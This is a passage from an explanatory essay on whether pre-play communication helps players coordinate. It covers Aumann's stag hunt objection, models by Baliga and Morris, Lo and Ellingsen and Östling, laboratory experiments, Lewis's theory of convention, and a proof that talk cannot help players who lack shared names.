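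More generally, if the listener has two actions and every kind of speaker prefers the same one whatever she herself does, then all messages used in equilibrium must have the same effect on the listener. Suppose one message made the listener more likely to take the preferred action than another did. Anyone sending the less effective message could then do better by switching to the more effective one and keeping her own action the same, which contradicts equilibrium.

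The proof doesn't depend on what the messages mean, so it applies to strangers' sounds as well as English sentences, and it also applies to the stag hunt. There is still an equilibrium in which Artemis says "stag" and both hunt stag, but Calliope learns nothing from the word because she already expects Artemis to hunt stag.

Truthful talk works in the model when two conditions hold. First, whatever the speaker plans to do, she must want the listener to choose the listener's own best response. Second, the equilibrium that follows must be the one she would choose if she could publicly commit to an action. Baliga and Morris show the need for the second condition by setting x at −11 for a low-cost firm 1 and −1 for firm 2. Firm 1 would now get −1 if both invested and 0 if neither did, while firm 2 still prefers joint investment. Firm 1 has no reason to mislead firm 2 about its action, but it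 will claim a high cost so that neither invests.

Small changes to the setup can overturn the negative result. If the listener has three actions, speakers who rank them in the same order may still differ on whether they prefer the middle one for certain to a gamble between the best and the worst, so their messages can convey a little information. Messages can also be informative when both firms speak. In another of Baliga and Morris's examples, x is 1 and each firm privately has a cost of 10, 90 or 110, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Firms with a cost of 10 or 110 send one message, and firms with a cost of 90 send another. Firms with a cost of 10 invest if the two messages match, firms with a cost of 90 invest only if both have sent the second message, and firms with a cost of 110 never invest.

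A firm with a cost of 110 cares only about the chance that its partner invests. That chance is 1/2 if the firm sends the first message and 1/3 if it sends the second, so it sends the first. A firm with a cost of 90 has an expected payoff of 1/2 from the first message and 11/3 from the second, so it sends the second. In the best equilibrium without talk, where only firms with a cost of 10 invest, its expected payoff would be 1/2. Talk therefore helps here without promises to invest. The firms keenest to invest and those that never will both send the first message, and both sides have to know this code.

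How far these results apply to Artemis depends on how likely she is to be a committed rabbit hunter. If only one firm in twenty had a high cost, firm 2 could be 95 per cent sure that its partner had a low one, and there would be an equilibrium with investment even without talk. Artemis's promise can't reveal which kind of hunter she is, but if committed rabbit hunters are rare, Calliope may be willing to hunt stag without knowing.

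### Lo's language game

Lo reached a similar conclusion without adding private information, by assuming that a listener may ignore a message but never reverse it. The players then repeatedly discard weakly dominated strategies, which are those for which some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better.

A shared language includes tone. If Pat says "You'd better go to the opera" with a sarcasm that Chris recognises, both understand that Pat means the other event. Lo therefore needs to consider only sincere speech. Lo justifies ruling out reversed meanings by arguing that a listener who expects to learn the speaker's plan will take the words in their usual sense, and one who expects to learn nothing will respond to every message the same way.

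The first example is the battle of the sexes, in which only Pat, who prefers the opera, speaks. These are Pat's payoffs against each plan Chris might have.

| Pat's plan | Chris always goes to the opera | Chris always goes to the fight | Chris follows the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "opera", go to the opera | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Say "fight", go to the opera | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Say "opera", go to the fight | 0 | 1 | 0 |
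| Say "fight", go to the fight | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If Pat is going to the opera, saying "opera" is never worse than saying "fight", and it is better if Chris follows the message. The same holds for saying "fight" when going to the fight. With the two dishonest plans discarded, Pat always does what he or she announced. Chris then does at least as well by following the message as by ignoring it, and sometimes better, so both of Chris's other plans can be discarded too. Pat can now choose the meeting place by naming it, and picks the opera, so the only outcome left is the speaker's favourite.

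The argument would fail at its first step if Chris could reverse the message. If Chris went to the fight on hearing "opera" and to the opera on hearing "fight", then Pat, when planning to go to the opera, would get 0 by saying "opera" and 2 by saying "fight". Neither message could then be safely discarded, so the result needs a shared language even though both players have every reason to be truthful.

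Lo contrasts this with an investment game that has the structure of a stag hunt. Each player gets 2 if both invest and 0 if neither does. If only one invests, the investor gets −1 and the other player gets 1. The speaker's payoffs are as follows.

| Speaker's plan | Listener always invests | Listener never invests | Listener follows the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "invest", invest | 2 | −1 | 2 |
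| Say "not", invest | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Say "invest", don't invest | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Say "not", don't invest | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A speaker wants the listener to invest whether or not the speaker plans to invest, so either way the speaker should say "invest". This eliminates both plans that involve saying "not", and the listener can't tell from the word whether the speaker will invest. Investing gives the listener 2 rather than 1 if the speaker invests, but −1 rather than 0 if the speaker doesn't. No more plans can be eliminated, so every combination of actions remains possible, including the one in which the listener trusts the speaker and invests alone.

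Investing is much less risky with these payoffs than with Aumann's, since a player need only be 50 per cent sure that the partner will invest. Talk still fails to guarantee investment, which again shows that the spillover causes the problem, not the size of the risk. In the published version, Lo proves that if the game meets a self-signalling condition, the speaker is guaranteed the payoff she could get by publicly committing to an action. If the game violates a weaker form of that condition, the players may fail to coordinate.

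Sometimes only part of a message is credible. In another of Lo's examples, both members of a couple prefer going out to staying at home, but once they are out she wants to avoid him and he wants to find her. He can trust her when she says she is going out, because she wants him to go out only if she is going too, but he can't trust what she says about where. After the same kind of elimination, neither stays at home and each gets a payoff of at least 2, compared with 1 if both stay in.

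The ban on reversal is less convincing when interests are opposed. In matching pennies, where the listener wins by choosing the same side of a coin as the speaker, Lo's first step removes every plan in which the speaker tells the truth. A listener who followed this reasoning could win every time by choosing the opposite of what the speaker announced. Lo instead treats the announcement as uninformative and has the listener ignore it.

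Lo's result means that joint investment is no longer guaranteed, but it is still possible, because it survives the elimination along with everything else. Equilibrium analysis doesn't settle what the players will do either. Crawford finds two sensible equilibria in the stag hunt when the players understand each other's words, one in which the speaker says she will hunt stag and does, and one in which she says she will hunt rabbits and does.

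### Honest and credulous players

Farrell and Rabin find Aumann's argument forceful but suspect that talking would still help the two hunters a great deal. They don't offer a model of this behaviour. Ellingsen and Östling provide one by adding messages to the level-k model, in which each player above level 0 replies optimally to a player one level below. Their level-0 player doesn't understand the payoffs. She picks an action at random, ignores what she hears and, having no reason to lie, truthfully announces what she will do.

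| Level | As speaker | As listener |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Chooses at random and says so truthfully | Chooses at random |
| 1 | Says "rabbits" and hunts rabbits | Does what the speaker announces |
| 2 and above | Says "stag" and hunts stag | Does what the speaker announces |

A level-1 speaker thinks Calliope will choose at random, so the speaker hunts rabbits, the risk-dominant action. A level-1 listener thinks the speaker is honest and joins her in whatever she announces. A level-2 speaker expects such a listener, so she can get a payoff of 9 by saying "stag" and hunting it. A level-2 listener expects to hear "rabbits". If she hears "stag", she concludes that the message came from an honest level-0 speaker, so she hunts stag too. Two players at level 2 or above therefore always hunt stag. Without talk, everyone from level 1 up would hunt rabbits.

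In this model the message does carry information, because level-1 speakers say "rabbits" and higher levels say "stag". No speaker says "stag" while planning to hunt rabbits, as Aumann's liar does. A level-1 speaker believes that her message will be ignored, so she would gain nothing by lying, and Ellingsen and Östling assume that people tell the truth when they are indifferent. A level-2 speaker is certain that the listener will believe her, so she prefers to keep her word.

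The speaker again has reason to lie if she is less certain of being believed. Suppose she thinks that 60 per cent of listeners will believe her and that the rest choose at random. After she says "stag", the chance that Calliope hunts stag is 80 per cent. Hunting stag is then worth 7.2 to the speaker and hunting rabbits 7.8, so she does best to say "stag" and hunt rabbits. Ellingsen and Östling report that their results largely hold in a related model where players expect a mixture of lower levels, but in Aumann's game the speaker's choice depends on that mixture.

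In the model, hunters can also do better when both speak than when only one does. A level-1 player who will hear from her partner intends to do whatever the partner announces, so she can't predict her own action and sends a message at random. Two level-1 players then reach each of the four outcomes equally often and average 6. Any other pair of players at level 1 or higher hunts stag, and each gets 9. If a fraction p of players are at level 1 and the rest are higher, the average payoff is 9 − 3p² when both speak and 9 − 2p when only one does. Two-way talk is better if fewer than two-thirds of players are at level 1.

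All of this depends on the preference for truth. Ellingsen and Östling state that without it, communication has no effect in their model. The preference they assume only breaks ties, so it would not stop a speaker who expected to gain from a lie, as Aumann's speaker does. Some people may dislike lying more than that, and a successful lie in the stag hunt is worth only 1, so some rabbit hunters may admit their plan. If Calliope starts out thinking stag and rabbits equally likely, an announcement of "stag" will convince her only if at least six in seven rabbit hunters would have admitted their plan. If she starts out 80 per cent confident of stag, three in seven is enough.

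Ellingsen and Östling think that a message can also reassure the listener that the speaker understands the game. In their example, one player can take a safe 10 or try for 11 and risk getting 0. The risky choice yields 11 if the partner chooses the action that is always best for the partner. A player who was certain of the partner's rationality would take the risk without any message, but many people would hesitate to risk 10 to gain 1. Hearing the partner announce that action could reassure them. Calliope might likewise take "I'll hunt stag" as evidence that Artemis has seen why stag is better, though a clever player who planned to hunt rabbit could say it too.

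Crawford reaches the same result for one-way talk in the stag hunt, starting from honest level-0 speakers and level-0 listeners who choose at random. If those listeners were credulous instead, even a level-1 speaker would say "stag" and hunt it, because she would expect Calliope to join her. Higher-level speakers tell the truth in the stag hunt because they expect to benefit, not because level-0 players are honest and credulous. In Crawford's similar model of the Allies' fake preparations to invade Calais before the Normandy landings, level-0 listeners are credulous, but level-1 speakers lie and level-1 listeners reverse what they hear.

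Level-0 honesty also requires the words to have a literal meaning, and Ellingsen and Östling say they assume a common language. Suppose Calliope thinks "stag" means rabbit and "rabbit" means stag. A level-2 Artemis says "stag", expects Calliope to believe her, and hunts stag. Calliope does believe her, but thinks Artemis has promised to hunt rabbits, so she hunts rabbits. Artemis gets 0, whereas without talk each of them would have got 7.

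## What do people do when they can talk before a stag hunt?

If Aumann is right, Calliope should ignore Artemis's promise to hunt stag. Farrell and Rabin suspected that the promise would help anyway. Economists have tested this since the early 1990s by paying people, mostly students, to play stag hunts with and without messages. Partners were anonymous and changed from round to round, and the actions had neutral labels such as "A" and "B".

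### One speaker or two

In Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross's *Communication in coordination games* (1992), players earned 1,000 points each if both hunted stag. A player who hunted stag alone earned nothing, and one who hunted rabbit earned 800 whatever the partner did. Some pairs played in silence, some had one player announce an intended action, and some had both players announce at once. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, both players hunted stag in 0 per cent of silent pairs, 53 per cent of pairs with one speaker and 90 per cent of pairs with two.

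In the same team's experiments on the battle of the sexes, where Pat prefers the opera and Chris the fight, pairs coordinated more often when only one player could speak. Crawford (1998) reports in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* that they coordinated 95 per cent of the time with one speaker, 55 per cent when both spoke once and 63 per cent when both had several rounds to talk. In Crawford's explanation, Pat and Chris need something to decide who gives way, and having only one speaker does that. Stag hunters already agree on the best outcome and need reassurance, which each can give the other.

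These stag hunt results don't settle the dispute with Aumann, because a rabbit hunter had nothing to gain by lying.

### Adding a reason to lie

Clark and colleagues compared those payoffs with a version of Aumann's. In this second game, a rabbit hunter earned 700 points if the partner also hunted rabbits and 900 if the partner hunted stag, so a rabbit hunter whose lie persuaded the partner to hunt stag gained 200 points. The other payoffs stayed the same. In Manchester, 160 participants played ten rounds, each with a different partner. In the sessions with talk, both players completed the sentence "I intend to choose" on a computer before they acted.

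People promised stag about equally often in the two games, in 86 per cent of announcements in the game without the reason to lie and 81 per cent in the game with it. But when both players had promised stag, both hunted it 137 times out of 148 in the first game and only 32 times out of 130 in the second. Overall, talk raised the share of pairs hunting stag together from 2 to 70 per cent in the first game, and from 5.5 to 18.5 per cent in the second.

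Clark and colleagues provide the best laboratory evidence for Aumann's view. Even when both players of Aumann's game had promised to hunt stag, they did so only half the time. Hunting stag was worthwhile only for a player at least 87.5 per cent sure that the partner would do the same. Clark and colleagues calculate that the most profitable policy was to promise stag and always hunt rabbits.

Talk still had some effect. The share of players hunting stag in Aumann's game rose from 19 to 42 per cent, which shouldn't happen if everyone ignores messages. But many of them hunted alone, and the share of mismatched pairs rose from 27 to 47 per cent. These rates imply that the average payoff fell from about 649 points without talk to 638 with it. In the game without a reason to lie, the average payoff rose from 684 to 886.

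A smaller third experiment gave people a reason to be honest. A rabbit hunter now earned 900 if the partner also hunted rabbits but 700 if the partner hunted stag. A promise of stag was therefore self-signalling, because someone planning to hunt rabbits had no reason to make it. Players also needed to be only 75 per cent confident that their partner would hunt stag to do so themselves, less than before. Yet just half of the announcements were for stag, and pairs mostly settled on rabbits. They usually kept their agreements, 18 times out of 25 for stag and 21 out of 22 for rabbits. Clark and colleagues suggest that 900 was too close to the 1,000 from hunting stag together for people to risk proposing it. Players can therefore believe each other and still use talk to coordinate on the worse equilibrium.

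### Promising first, deciding afterwards

Charness obtained a much more favourable result with Aumann's payoffs. He had 252 people in Barcelona play ten rounds within groups of six. In each pair, one randomly chosen player marked a slip of paper to say "I intend to play A" or "I intend to play B", and then both players chose their actions. The payoffs were ten times Aumann's, so hunting stag together paid 90 each. He also varied what a lone stag hunter earned.

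| Lone stag hunter's payoff | Confidence needed to hunt stag | Both hunt stag, no message | Both hunt stag, one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.7% | 21% | 84% |
| 10 | 85.7% | 13% | 88% |
| 0 (Aumann's game) | 87.5% | 17% | 86% |

The effect of a message hardly changed with the risk. Without messages, pairs increasingly settled on rabbits as the rounds went by, but with a message their choices changed little. In Aumann's own game, senders kept 79 of their 89 promises to hunt stag. That is 88.8 per cent, just above the 87.5 per cent needed to make trusting the sender the better choice.

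Charness used a prisoner's dilemma, in which cheating a cooperative partner raised a player's payoff from 90 to 120, to test whether people simply felt bound by what they had written. Senders promised to cooperate 71 times out of 90 and kept the promise 7 times, so they were willing to break a written promise when they clearly gained by it.

In another treatment, senders had to choose their action before writing the message, and receivers knew this. Farrell had suggested that Aumann's objection would be compelling in this case. When a lone stag hunter earned 10, 38 per cent of pairs hunted stag together, compared with 88 per cent when the message came first. In one group, players hunted stag after every promise of stag, while in another they almost never did. The most cautious statistical test found no significant difference between this treatment and play without messages, though other tests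 suggested that the messages helped a little.

In Charness's experiment, 53 per cent of senders hunted rabbits when they chose their action before sending a message, compared with 9 per cent when the message came first. Rabbit hunters were about equally honest in the two treatments. Their messages admitted the choice in 32 of 95 cases (34 per cent) when the action came first and 11 of 30 (37 per cent) when the message did. This fits Farrell's idea that making the promise first can change what the sender decides to do.

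Charness concludes that a promise to hunt stag conveys information, but judging by the counts, it did little to distinguish stag hunters from rabbit hunters. Nearly every stag hunter sent it, and so did about two-thirds of rabbit hunters, so stag hunters were only about one and a half times as likely to send it. For a receiver who began at even odds, they would have to be seven times as likely to make hunting stag worthwhile. Receivers probably trusted the message because they expected most people who could speak first to hunt stag.

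The incentive to lie mattered in Barcelona too. Under Cooper's payoffs, a rabbit hunter gains nothing by lying, and when Charness used them there, senders who hunted rabbits admitted it in 20 of 23 cases. With Clark's version of Aumann's payoffs, they admitted it in none of 13. Aumann was right about what rabbit hunters would say, but Farrell and Rabin better predicted how often people in this experiment would hunt stag.

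### Why the results differ

When Charness used Clark's payoffs and allowed one written message, 84 per cent of his pairs hunted stag together, compared with 18.5 per cent in Manchester. The payoffs can't explain this gap. Charness suggests that people may find two simultaneous messages harder to interpret, trust handwriting more than a computer message, or hold different beliefs about others in different places, but he could not tell which of these mattered.

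Agranov (2024), in *Communication in stag hunt games*, tested how the number of speakers affects coordination with 136 people recruited online in the United States, each in one of six treatments. In the standard stag hunt, where both players gained equally from hunting stag, both hunted stag over the last five of 15 rounds in 20 per cent of pairs when neither could speak, 90 per cent when one could, and 51 per cent when both could. A lone speaker announced stag 92 per cent of the time, and both players nearly always followed the announcement. When both spoke, they both announced stag 62 per cent of the time, and they tended to hunt stag only when they had both announced it.

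This shows how a second speaker can do harm by giving the pair another chance to hear a doubtful message. But it doesn't explain the Manchester results, where both players promised stag in 65 per cent of pairs, and three-quarters of those pairs then broke the agreement. It also conflicts with Cooper's finding that two speakers do better. In a wider review, *Communication in Games*, Agranov finds that one-way messages are highly effective in stag hunts with equal payoffs, and that results for two-way messages vary more from study to study.

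Agranov's online experiment also included a game with the same total payoffs in which only one player gained from moving to the efficient outcome. Pairs reached that outcome 2 per cent of the time without communication, 27 per cent with one speaker and 28 per cent with two. People still mostly did what a lone speaker announced, but speakers proposed the efficient outcome less than half the time. Even the player who would gain from it proposed it only 38 per cent of the time.

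### Nine people at once

One partner's promise may be enough for a pair, but a single doubter can make a larger group fail. In *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, Blume and Ortmann (2007) studied groups of nine in which each person chose an effort from 1 to 7. In their minimum game, each person earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for every unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for every unit of their own. Each earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. Someone who chose 7 while another person chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

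If the others will choose either 7 or 1, 7 is a better choice than 1 only if the chance that all eight choose 7 is at least one half. If they decide independently, each must be about 92 per cent likely to choose 7. In a second game, payoffs depended on the group's median effort, so one cautious person could not spoil the outcome for everyone else.

A total of 252 people took part in 28 sessions of eight rounds. In the sessions with talk, everyone sent a number from 1 to 7 before each round, and the screen showed how many people had sent each number. Blume and Ortmann counted a session as successful if at least five of its nine participants ended up choosing 7.

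| Game | Successful sessions, silent | Successful sessions, with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Median effort | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Minimum effort | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

In the minimum game, about 80 per cent of people chose 7 in the first round, with or without messages. In three of the four sessions without messages, however, one person chose 1 at the start and the others soon lowered their effort. Messages usually stopped this decline. Average earnings over eight rounds were about $7.60 with messages and $4.44 without.

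The minimum game has the feature that worried Aumann, because players are never worse off when others work harder, whatever effort they plan to make themselves. Even so, 86 per cent of those who announced 7 in the first round chose it. This favours Farrell and Rabin, but two sessions went badly, with one settling around efforts of 4 and 5 and the other falling to 1. In these sessions many people announced 7 and chose something lower, while others announced 1 and chose it. People in one of them earned $3.90 on average, less than in any silent session. Blume and Ortmann think messages can stop being useful once people have repeatedly seen them fail.

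### Giving a reason

Most of these experiments let people state only an intended action. Dugar and Shahriar (2018), in *Restricted and free-form cheap-talk and the scope for efficient coordination*, compared such fixed statements with messages that people wrote themselves. In their stag hunts, the fixed statements worked no better than no communication. Free-form messages helped, and most of them gave a reason for choosing the efficient action. Fixed messages that included a reason worked as well as free-form ones.

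Giving a reason may be better evidence that the speaker understands the game than a bare announcement is. Agranov describes a similar result in a game where both players ranked the outcomes the same way. Two-part fixed messages worked as well as free writing, but one-part messages did not. Charness succeeded with a single bare sentence, though, so a reason isn't always necessary.

The difficulty of the game also matters. Charness, Feri and colleagues had people play on networks, where each person interacts only with certain others. Fixed messages worked quite well in a network stag hunt. In a harder game, where the most efficient outcome was not an equilibrium, fixed messages had little effect, but free-form chat was very effective. People can also use talk to learn what game they are playing. *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game* (2025) found that communication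 increased cooperation in a stag hunt that students had to discover together.

### Chat before a repeated game

In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021) let groups of four chat freely before a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, everyone earned $20 if all four cooperated. A lone defector earned $29. If at least one of the other three defected, a player earned $2 for cooperating and $11 for defecting.

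Defecting always pays more in a single round, but repetition can turn the game into a stag hunt. Suppose each player either always defects or cooperates until somebody defects. The outcome then depends on the discount factor, which measures how much the next round counts compared with this one. In the experiment, it was the probability that the game would continue for another round. Games lasted four rounds on average when this probability was 3/4, and two when it was 1/2. The table gives a player's expected total earnings.

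| Player's plan | Plans of the other three | Discount factor 3/4 | Discount factor 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until someone defects | All do the same | $80 | $40 |
| Always defect | All cooperate until someone defects | $62 | $40 |
| Cooperate until someone defects | At least one always defects | $35 | $13 |
| Always defect | At least one always defects | $44 | $22 |

At 3/4, the game has the structure of Aumann's game. A player who expects the others to cooperate earns more by joining them, $80 instead of $62. But a player who plans to defect also wants the others to cooperate, because he then earns $62 instead of $44. A promise to cooperate is therefore self-committing but not self-signalling. At 1/2, a player who trusts the others earns $40 either way, so he no longer gains anything by keeping the promise.

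Groups played ten games in silence and then ten more with chat before each. Vespa and colleagues compared cooperation in the last five games with cooperation in groups that stayed silent throughout.

| Treatment | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No chat, discount factor 3/4 | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| Chat, discount factor 3/4 | 98.8% | 80.6% |
| Chat, discount factor 1/2 | 30.0% | 4.4% |

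The result at 3/4 is strong evidence for Farrell and Rabin, because chat produced cooperation among four people who each had a reason to make false promises, even after ten games without it. The failure at 1/2 doesn't favour either side, because Farrell and Rabin also count a promise as credible only if the speaker would want to keep it, and here the speaker was at best indifferent. Vespa and colleagues did not test fixed messages, so their results can't show whether a bare promise would have been enough.

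### Words the players already knew

In all these experiments, people understood the messages from the start. Crawford notes that experimenters ensured this either by limiting messages to the labels of the actions or by letting people use their own language. Blume and Ortmann never told participants that the message "7" meant an effort of 7, but the meaning was obvious. When someone heard a promise to hunt stag and hunted rabbits anyway, it was probably because they doubted what their partner would do. The experiments therefore test whether people believe messages they already understand.

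If receivers had cared only about their expected earnings, Charness's rates of coordination could not have been so high if they had also had much doubt about what the messages meant. Suppose a receiver in Aumann's game thought there was a 2 per cent chance of having misread the message, and that the sender would hunt rabbits in that case. The chance that the sender would hunt stag would fall from 88.8 to 87 per cent, and the receiver would expect to earn more by hunting rabbits.

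Some of the messages also needed more language than names for the two actions. Clark and colleagues speculate that "I want you to choose Red" would help coordination less in Aumann's game than "I intend to choose Red", because only the second might count as giving one's word. Two strangers who had learned only a sound for stag and a sound for rabbits could not yet express that difference, or give the kind of reason that helped Dugar and Shahriar's participants.

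## If the meaning of a message is a convention, can talk create the first one?

The people in those experiments already knew what the words meant. Without that knowledge, Roberto can't tell which of the three restaurants Susan's sound stands for, and she can only explain it with more sounds that he doesn't understand.

Talk is supposed to help Susan and Roberto coordinate on a restaurant, but settling on one of the six possible codes for her three sounds is also a coordination problem. If Susan tries to announce her code with six further sounds, there are 720 ways to match those sounds to the codes. Each explanation she adds depends on another understanding with Roberto that they don't yet have.

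### From Quine to Lewis

Philosophers encountered this regress when they asked where language came from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Bertrand Russell thought it hard to imagine "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" agreeing to call a cow a cow.

In *Truth by Convention*, Quine (1936) found a version of the regress in logic. On the view he examined, logical truths are true because people have adopted conventions for words such as "if", "not" and "every". There are infinitely many logical truths, so people couldn't adopt them one at a time and would need general rules. But it takes logic to get from a general rule to a particular truth. The words raise the same difficulty, because someone who doesn't understand "if" and "every" can't follow a rule that uses them.

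Quine noted that definitions avoid the problem because a definition is only an abbreviation, which people can do without until they have enough words to state it. Susan and Roberto would therefore need to acquire only a small first vocabulary without talking.

He also considered a way out, which was that people might adopt a convention through their behaviour and put it into words later, just as they speak before anyone writes a grammar. He conceded that this fits what people do. But he found it hard to tell such behaviour from behaviour that follows no convention, and he worried that "convention" would become "an idle label".

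David Lewis set out to answer Quine in *Convention* (1969). In his first definition, a regularity in how a group behaves in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform provided the others do. His fuller definition adds that all this is common knowledge and that some other regularity would have served. Calling a behavior a convention therefore means more than that everyone does it. Driving on the right is a convention in the United States because Americans do it because other Americans do, and they would want to switch to the left if everyone else switched. Eating is not a convention, since people would eat regardless of what others did.

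This definition doesn't mention agreement. A convention lasts because people's expectations fit together, and Lewis treats agreement as only one source of such expectations. Another is salience, the quality that makes a focal point stand out. Even the worst option can serve as a focal point if the players notice it and expect each other to notice it.

The third source is precedent. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. To restore the connection, one person had to ring back while the other waited. It became the habit for the original caller to ring back, though it would have worked almost as well for the person called to do it, or the older of the two. After a few such calls, people expected the original caller to ring back, so they kept following the same pattern.

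Lewis applied this account to messages through what he called signalling problems. In his example, a sexton can see whether the British soldiers are staying put, coming by land or coming by sea. Paul Revere can't see them, but has to decide whether to go home, warn people of an attack by land or warn of one by sea. The sexton can hang zero, one or two lanterns in the belfry. Both men want Revere's action to match what the soldiers are doing.

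The sexton needs a plan that links facts to lanterns, and Revere needs one that links lanterns to actions. Six pairs of plans always lead Revere to the right action, and each pair is an equilibrium. If the two men keep to one pair because each expects the other to, they have a convention, however those expectations arose, and that convention determines what two lanterns mean.

Susan's sounds have the same structure, with her destination in place of the soldiers' route. Suppose she whistles twice one evening and she and Roberto happen to choose the same restaurant. If she whistles twice again the following week, both may remember and go back. If they do, they have a one-word code.

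### Does salience need an agreement of its own?

Margaret Gilbert objected that seeing that an option stands out gives one player no reason to choose it, because she can't assume that the other will choose it too. Brian Skyrms similarly asked how it becomes common knowledge that people will pick the salient option. Lewis had suggested that people may pick it as a last resort, or expect others to do so, or expect others to expect it. The expectation is enough, even if nobody actually tends to pick the salient option. That explains how salience can work among people who know they are alike, but not how strangers would learn that they are alike.

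Precedent has a similar weakness, which Lewis himself saw. Suppose I rang you yesterday, the line went dead and I rang back. Today you rang me, and the line has gone dead again. "The same person rings back" and "the original caller rings back" both fit what happened yesterday, but I should ring back under the first rule and you should under the second. Lewis thought there are always countless analogies like these, and that precedent works only because people find the same few natural.

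Sanjeev Goyal, Maarten Janssen and Robert Sugden developed this point into a criticism of theories in which players learn from experience, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Roberto's past choices might fit both "always the second restaurant" and "the second restaurant until tonight, then the third". Players who extend the pattern in different ways will miss each other, so they first have to coordinate on how to extend it. Sugden argued that every such theory still needs something like salience, in the form of shared psychological standards for which patterns to continue.

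*New Solutions, Old Problems*, a recent article on linguistic convention, argues that Lewis never solved the "Agreement Problem" of how anyone could join a linguistic convention without already having a language. As an account of human beings, his answer seems better than the article allows. People have similar senses and habits of attention without having to agree on them, so the regress can stop there. But messages didn't create this similarity, and two strangers may not be alike in the way they need.

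Other critics think Lewis asked for too much. Tyler Burge argued that an isolated people who believe theirs is the only possible language still speak it by convention. Barr (2004), in *Establishing conventional communication systems*, questioned the need for common knowledge. In Barr's computer simulations, "egocentric" agents talked in pairs and adjusted their use of symbols without tracking what the whole community knew. They still arrived at a shared system, most reliably when they updated on local rather than population-wide information. On this view, Susan and Roberto need to find out whether their exchanges worked, but they don't need to reason about each other's reasoning.

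Some philosophers also doubt that conventions could fix the meanings of the infinitely many sentences in a full language. Susan and Roberto need only three words, so this objection matters less here.

### Two players with private names

Lewis's answer relies on what the players have in common, which leaves open what talk can do for two players who share nothing relevant to their choice.

Suppose Susan and Roberto each choose one of n restaurants, and each gets 1 if they choose the same one and 0 if they don't. Each has a list of the restaurants, numbered from 1 to n, and knows them only by these numbers. Susan's number 1 may be any number on Roberto's list. There are n! ways to pair her numbers with his, all equally likely, and nothing either of them observes before choosing depends on which pairing is correct.

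They can have any other help they want. They can talk in fluent English for as long as they like, toss coins in private or in front of each other, and follow a plan they made together beforehand.

Susan can base her first message only on her own numbers and coin tosses. Roberto can base his reply only on his own numbers, coin tosses and her message. Each later message and final choice can likewise depend only on that person's own numbers, coin tosses and the messages so far. If someone secretly reordered Roberto's list, the conversation would be the same and each of them would choose the same number. Their choices are therefore independent of the true pairing.

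Now take any number i on Susan's list and any number j on Roberto's. Of the n! pairings, (n − 1)! join i to j, since the remaining n − 1 numbers can pair up in any way. The chance that i and j are the same restaurant is therefore (n − 1)!/n! = 1/n. Let P(i, j) be the probability that Susan ends up choosing i and Roberto j. Because their choices are independent of the pairing, the chance that they meet is

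the sum over all i and j of P(i, j) × 1/n = 1/n,

since the probabilities P(i, j) add up to 1.

Every plan does exactly this well. The proof doesn't assume that the players are in equilibrium, or that they are rational, honest or trusting. It also holds for conversations of any length, so talking for an hour before the first dinner gives the players no better chance of coordinating than guessing silently.

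With two restaurants, the lists are equally likely to be in the same order or in opposite orders.

| Susan's and Roberto's choices | Lists in the same order | Lists in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | They meet | They miss |
| 1 and 2 | They miss | They meet |
| 2 and 1 | They miss | They meet |
| 2 and 2 | They meet | They miss |

Talk can move the pair from one row to another, for example from having no idea what to do to firmly agreeing that both will choose number 1. But every row gives them a 1/2 chance of meeting. Even if Susan says "I'm going to my number 1" and Roberto understands and fully believes her, he will find her only half the time.

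*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar example without the talk. Two strangers each pull one of ten identical levers and earn a point if they pull the same one, so their expected score is 0.1. Zero-shot coordination means coordinating with a partner at the first meeting, without having trained together. Hu and colleagues had in mind machines from independent designers, such as self-driving cars made by different firms. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) makes the idea of a problem without labels precise by treating two descriptions as the same problem if renaming the players, states, actions and observations in one produces the other.

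### Ways round the proof

The proof fails if the players observe something that depends on the true pairing. If Susan and Roberto are standing in the same street and she points at a restaurant, her gesture depends on the restaurant itself and not on her number for it, so Roberto can see which one she means and find it on his own list.

*Higher-Order Uncertainty About Language* (Blume and Board, 2013) notes that earlier writers had proposed eye contact, public announcements and "copresence" as sources of common knowledge. But players without a shared language need more than an event they both observe. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two diners watch the same coin toss and go to Luigi's if it lands heads and Fabio's if tails. Players with private names for the restaurants can't use the coin, because "heads means Luigi's" requires a common name for Luigi's.

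Pointing also has to be understood as an invitation. With two restaurants, Susan's pointing distinguishes one from the other, so "go where I point" and "avoid where I point" would work equally well if both players followed the same rule. With three or more, the first rule is better, because players who avoided the place she pointed at would still have to guess among the rest. Pointing therefore depends least on a prior convention when there are more than two options.

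Payoffs can single out an option, as pointing would. When Hu and colleagues reduce the prize on one of the ten levers to 0.9, the players can tell that lever apart by its payoff. If both pull it, each gets 0.9. If they guess among the nine better levers, they match one time in nine and get 0.11 on average. The lever is an example of Lewis's uniquely bad option, and so is Susan and Roberto's station diner. If meeting there paid 1.5 instead of 1, they would do better to go there every time, without talking, than to guess among the good restaurants.

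A common past makes some pairings more likely than others. Suppose there are two restaurants, and nine times in ten both lists come from the same guidebook, in the same order. If Susan and Roberto both choose number 1, they meet 90 per cent of the time. More generally, the sum in the proof shows that they can't meet more often than they would by using the pair of numbers, one from each list, most likely to match. Talk can't raise that limit, but it can help them settle on which pair to use. People whose languages partly overlap are in a similar position.

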